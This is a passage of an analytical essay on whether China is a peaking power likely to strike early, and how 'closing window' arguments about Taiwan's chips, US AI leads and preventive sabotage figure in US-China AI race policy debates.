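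Hass also draws on the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, who finds that Chinese leaders rarely, if ever, start wars to distract people from trouble at home, but do tend to react more harshly to outside challenges at such times. China fought India in 1962, for example, amid the turmoil of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous industrial campaign. This tendency would make a weakening China more dangerous in a crisis, even if its leaders had no plan to seize anything before it was too late. It also makes American pressure riskier, since Chinese leaders may see that pressure as an attempt to exploit their weakness.

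### The forecast and the record since 2022

Brands and Beckley expected the danger to be greatest in the 2020s. By December 2026, China had not attacked Taiwan or gone to war with anyone else, but it had put more pressure on its neighbours. Hass writes that Chinese forces have exercised more aggressively around Taiwan since Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in August 2022. Agee lists airspace incursions, cyberattacks and rehearsals for a blockade. Chinese coast guard ships have used water cannon against Philippine vessels near disputed reefs.

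China has also pressed the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that important industries need. AsiaOne reports that shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. But Trump and Xi also met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced new arrangements on trade and investment and began a dialogue on AI, though ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that it left Taiwan and technological competition unresolved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

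Analysts told Reuters that Xi was in no hurry and wanted to keep the talks going and the trade truce in place while giving up as little as possible. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This looks more like Deng's advice to bide one's time than a rush to act before an opportunity passes.

The Iran war makes this patience more significant. A government that expected its chances to worsen would have had good reason to consider moving against Taiwan while American stockpiles were low, but Xi spent the year arranging summits. One year is limited evidence, however. Stockpiles can take years to refill, so the opportunity may last. China's forces may also not be ready, since an invasion would require a huge landing under fire and Xi has purged many of his senior commanders.

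In AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), Brands called the Shenzhen meeting ridiculous and described an era of unrelenting competition and great-power proxy wars, from Ukraine to the Red Sea. He may be right about the era, but China did not start the war in Ukraine, and proxy wars fall short of the direct grab for territory that he and Beckley warn of.

Beckley's view has changed more. In *The Stagnant Order* he still thinks that China might attack Taiwan, partly because conquest would let its leaders look like empire builders while their country stagnates. But he also writes that conquest has become harder and yields less, because nearly 90 percent of corporate assets in advanced economies are now intangible, such as software and patents, and an army cannot carry them off. This weakens the economic motive at the centre of his theory, which must then rely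 more on status and fear of unrest. He also takes seriously the idea of a "geriatric peace", in which ageing societies have less money and fewer young people for war. The median age in the major powers was in the mid-twenties before the First World War and is now about 40 or higher in all of them.

In the April 2026 interview he still calls China a massive threat. He says powers that slow down "don't mellow out" but spend more on strategic industries and the military, and then use threats to get through hard times. He thinks China fits this pattern extremely well, and points to its subsidised exports, Taiwan, the South China Sea and the border with India.

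But a confident China would probably do most of this too, since rising powers also build navies, press territorial claims and subsidise their industries. Even the rare-earth controls are consistent with either a confident China or a peaking one. Ratner writes that Beijing spent years working out where it could put the most pressure on Washington and building the means to do it, which suggests patience. Using that leverage before other countries open their own mines could suggest haste.

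Timing and appetite for risk would better show whether China's leaders fear decline or are confident. Leaders who fear decline should accept worse odds as their prospects worsen, and should dislike truces that give a rival time to rearm. An attack on Taiwan at poor odds, after a run of bad economic or military news, would be strong evidence for Brands and Beckley's thesis. It would count against the thesis if China reached the 2030s without using force, even though its growth had kept slowing and new American weapons were arriving, or if it moved money from the armed forces into pensions and health care. China's dealings with Washington in 2026 look more like those of a confident power, while its conduct around Taiwan and the Philippines could fit either explanation.

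Beckley's own theory can also explain the absence of war. In his cases that turned violent, a slowing state-run economy faced closing markets, whereas China's exports are growing quickly. But China would struggle to replace its foreign customers, because investment is falling and consumer spending is barely growing. In November 2026 a US senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and Chinese exports fall sharply, the following years will be a much harder test of Beckley's theory than the period since 2022.

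## The closing-window argument in AI race commentary

Writers on the AI race often warn that a window is closing, but they mean different windows. Some fear that China will attack before American AI puts it permanently behind. Others say the United States has only a short time to secure its lead. A third idea is that AI could rescue China from the decline Brands and Beckley expect. The fear of a Chinese attack is closest to the reasoning in *Danger Zone*, yet few of these writers cite the book.

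Brands writes about AI himself, but he makes a different argument. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, calls great-power competitions "fundamentally technological contests" and complains that President Trump is "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back". Asia Economy's translation of the column, Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, cites US officials' estimates that the American lead is up to two years. Brands worries that China is good at putting AI to work in factories and government, and that Trump has loosened the chip controls. He does not think the race is a sprint to a finish line. The column does not describe China as peaking or suggest that it might strike before AI leaves it behind.

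In September 2026 he moved further from the language of urgency, writing in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if Washington is thinking of pausing or pacing AI development, it must get serious about securing the same restraint from China. So he does not take the thesis he co-wrote to require the fastest possible race.

### Taiwan's chips and a reason to strike early

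The most concrete argument that China might attack Taiwan is based on where AI chips come from. American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all the most powerful ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Analysts long believed that this "silicon shield" protected the island, because a war would cut off China's supply too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the shield, because China has less to lose from a shutdown of Taiwan's factories if it can't buy as much from them.

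The United States would lose a great deal. TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024, began making Nvidia-grade chips there in 2025 and has committed over $100 billion to expansion. But chips made in Arizona still have to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, one of the last steps before customers can use them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They write of a "shrinking window of opportunity" because China will gain less by attacking as the United States becomes less dependent on Taiwan's chips. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen say that the window was still open in October 2026 and that TSMC was still irreplaceable.

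This argument gives a reason for a technological window to close at a particular time, which *Danger Zone* does not. But the deadline comes from construction in Arizona, and China would face it even if its economy were booming. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who mention neither Brands nor Beckley, count youth unemployment, the property slump and falling investor confidence among the reasons Xi might avoid a war. The peaking-power thesis holds only if fear of the future outweighs the caution that economic problems encourage.

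It is also unclear how much China would gain from an attack. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so an attack would slow the growth of American compute but not erase the existing lead, at least for a while. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter more than chips. Xi has told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, a Communist Party congress that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war could well come before either government takes AGI seriously, in which case AI would be at most a minor cause.

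### America's chance to lock in a lead

When American AI companies talk about a window, they usually mean one for the United States. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act quickly. The company estimates that the lead was several months or more in May 2026, and expects AI that transforms economies and militaries to arrive by 2028.

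Anthropic attributes China's closeness in the AI race to two workarounds. Chinese labs get American chips through smuggling and rented data centres in Southeast Asia, and they use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wants Washington to block both. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls, America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

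The urgency comes from a feedback loop. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and models, and those models help build their successors. A lead at the start of this process should grow. If Chinese labs have caught up by the time this loop speeds up, the United States may never get the same chance to pull ahead, so Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity".

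The paper's argument does not depend on China peaking, and it mentions neither Brands nor Beckley. A China with a young population and healthy finances would be a more formidable competitor, which would strengthen the case for tight controls. Slower growth might make the American lead safer by leaving China less money for AI. The spending gap is already large. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year.

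Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its figures deserve some caution. Its argument is internally consistent, but it conflicts with the peaking-power thesis about how China would respond to a large American lead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters Chinese aggression, whereas by Brands and Beckley's reasoning the approach of such an advantage could provoke it. Both could be true, because the race for a lead might make an attack more tempting until the lead is secure enough to deter one. The proposal to close the loopholes has a similar side effect. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad still depend on TSMC, so cutting off their access would give China less reason to want Taiwan's factories intact.

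The same phrase can also accompany quite different advice. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) recommends above all that the United States restore the strong inflow of foreign talent its technology sector has relied on.

### AI as a way out of decline

The idea that AI could restore China's growth is less developed than the other two. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists faster economic growth and greater productive capacity first among five ways AGI could shift the balance of power. Even the one extra percentage point of annual growth that Beckley expects from AI would matter to China if it got its share of the gains. China's working-age population is shrinking by about 0.8 percent a year, and the extra growth would roughly offset the direct loss of workers, but it would not pay off the country's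 debts or lead households to spend more.

If China's leaders expect such a recovery, they have good reason to wait, and the pressure to act early would fall on Washington. AI can therefore shorten or extend China's window, depending on which country Beijing expects it to help most. A commentator who warns both that AI will drive China to attack soon and that AI will help China overtake the United States needs to explain which of these China's leaders believe.

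### When waiting looks worse than war

A simple calculation shows how much depends on belief. Suppose that a state attacks if

(chance of winning now − expected chance of winning later) × stakes > cost of war

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 0.45 chance of winning a war now, the stakes are worth 100 and the cost of war is 20. If the state expects ordinary decline to reduce its chance to 0.35, it gains 0.10 × 100 = 10 by attacking now, which is less than the cost, so it waits. If it expects its rival's AI to reduce its chance to 0.10, it gains 35, which is more than the cost, so it attacks.

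Leaders would rarely be so certain. If they give the 0.10 outcome a 30 percent probability and otherwise expect 0.35, their expected chance later is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.275. Attacking now gains them 17.5, which is too little to justify attacking, so they wait. They would attack only if they gave the 0.10 outcome a probability above 40 percent. A few alarming intelligence reports could raise their estimate that far without any change in the military balance.

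Burdette and Demelash (2025) offer a fuller framework in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables: the shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would prevent it, what an attack would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes them in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

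The simple calculation leaves out the last of these because it treats a later war as certain. Suppose the state sees only a 50% chance of a later war, and that continued peace would leave it no worse off than it is now. Then the gain of 35 falls to 17.5, and the state waits even though it expects to be far weaker.

Cost matters just as much. An invasion of Taiwan would cost an enormous amount, but a cyberattack on a data centre or the sabotage of its power supply could cost little. If sabotage worked as well as war at a cost of 5, the state in the example would act even when it expected only ordinary decline. Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang had roughly this situation in mind when they proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which great powers deter one another from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to disable each other's projects. IAPS's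 *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument into three claims: China will expect near-total loss of power if only the United States has superintelligence, it will therefore sabotage American projects, and the United States will back down. Any one of these claims could be wrong. For example, China might fear losing power but respond by speeding up its own research instead of sabotaging American projects.

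Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In the passages that Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever reaches it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up, which reduces the pressure for war.

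They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This counts against using the closing window to predict a Chinese attack, because the United States currently looks more likely to have a monopoly to protect. A state that already has AGI would also know what the technology can do, while a state that is behind would have to go to war based on a forecast. American intervention is plausible enough that CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing AGI.

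### What Beijing expects from AGI

AI could push China towards war only if China's leaders believed that AGI was coming soon, that it would be decisive and that the United States would get it first. There is little public evidence that they believe this. In 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick called it debatable whether Xi expected AGI soon, and suggested that Beijing might be betting that the excitement was overblown. In a Brookings podcast (June 2026), Ryan Hass and his guests contrasted China's effort to integrate AI into its economy with the American push for AGI.

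CNAS reported in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post that collects reactions to the article, adds that Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. The company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

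Company plans do not tell us what Xi believes. The concern in *Qiushi* was that AI might escape human control, whereas the attack argument requires Beijing to fear that Americans will succeed in controlling it. Fear of losing control could still lead China to sabotage an American project, but it could also lead to agreements. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In the worked example's terms, Beijing has probably raised its estimate of the probability of a decisive American breakthrough, but there is no sign that the estimate is near the level at which war looks better than waiting.

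### From the thesis to AI policy

Even if China has peaked and its leaders are nervous, it does not follow that the United States should race to AGI, which may arrive too late. The weapons that Brands and Beckley recommend would help defend Taiwan whatever happens in AI. AGI could matter a great deal if it arrives within the danger zone, by 2028, as Anthropic expects. If it arrives in the 2030s, money spent on it will have done little for deterrence in the years that worry Brands and Beckley most. The Arizona factories have the same timing problem, since they will not end US dependence on Taiwan until the decade is nearly over.

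The closing-window argument also depends on an AI lead turning into other kinds of power. CNAS argues that neither country would dominate just by building AGI, because it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should count for so little. Anthropic replies that a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or drone swarms within weeks. This is easy to believe for hacking, because the weapon is software, but new ships and missiles take much longer.

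The central question is how quickly a lead in AI would become military dominance. The faster this happens, the more the United States gains by racing, but the more China has to fear and the stronger its reason to stop the United States. Advocates of racing therefore need to assume the same speed when they describe the benefits and when they consider how China will react.

Critics of the race think American policy is making the danger worse. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, warns that accelerating all-out while denying China chips could have results far worse than the threat itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. Both criticise a way of thinking about AI rather than Brands and Beckley in particular, but the objection applies to anyone who combines their thesis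 with a policy of racing. Chinese officials can hear American rhetoric such as Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's statement, in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

The obvious precedent for chip controls is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Like the embargo, the controls threaten to leave a rival further behind each year, but they set a much less urgent deadline. Japan was burning through its oil and could seize more in the Dutch East Indies. Chips are not used up as oil is, China makes some of its own, and the main benefit that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see in an attack on Taiwan is denying chips to the Americans.

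Some proposals aim to reduce the fear directly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. The RAND study favours dispersed and hardened data centres, which would make an attack less likely to work. These measures make sense if either side might panic, and they do not depend on knowing whether China has peaked.

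Supporters of the controls answer, with good evidence, that easing them would strengthen China. A Huawei executive admitted in 2024 that China faces "limited computing power", and DeepSeek's chief executive has called the shortage of advanced chips his company's biggest challenge. Brands fears that more chips would help China improve its cyberwarfare and drones. In the worked example, better access to chips raises China's expected chance of winning later. That removes a reason to attack now, but it also makes a later attack or threat more attractive.

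Washington would be trading some risk of a desperate attack in the 2020s for some risk of a confident one in the 2030s. Brands and Beckley consider the desperate attack the greater danger, so their own thesis gives them a reason to be more careful with chip controls than they are. The strength of that reason depends on whether Beijing sees advanced chips as a matter of survival, and so far it does not seem to. The closest parallel to 1941 would be a sudden, complete chip cutoff while American leaders were announcing that decisive AGI was months away.
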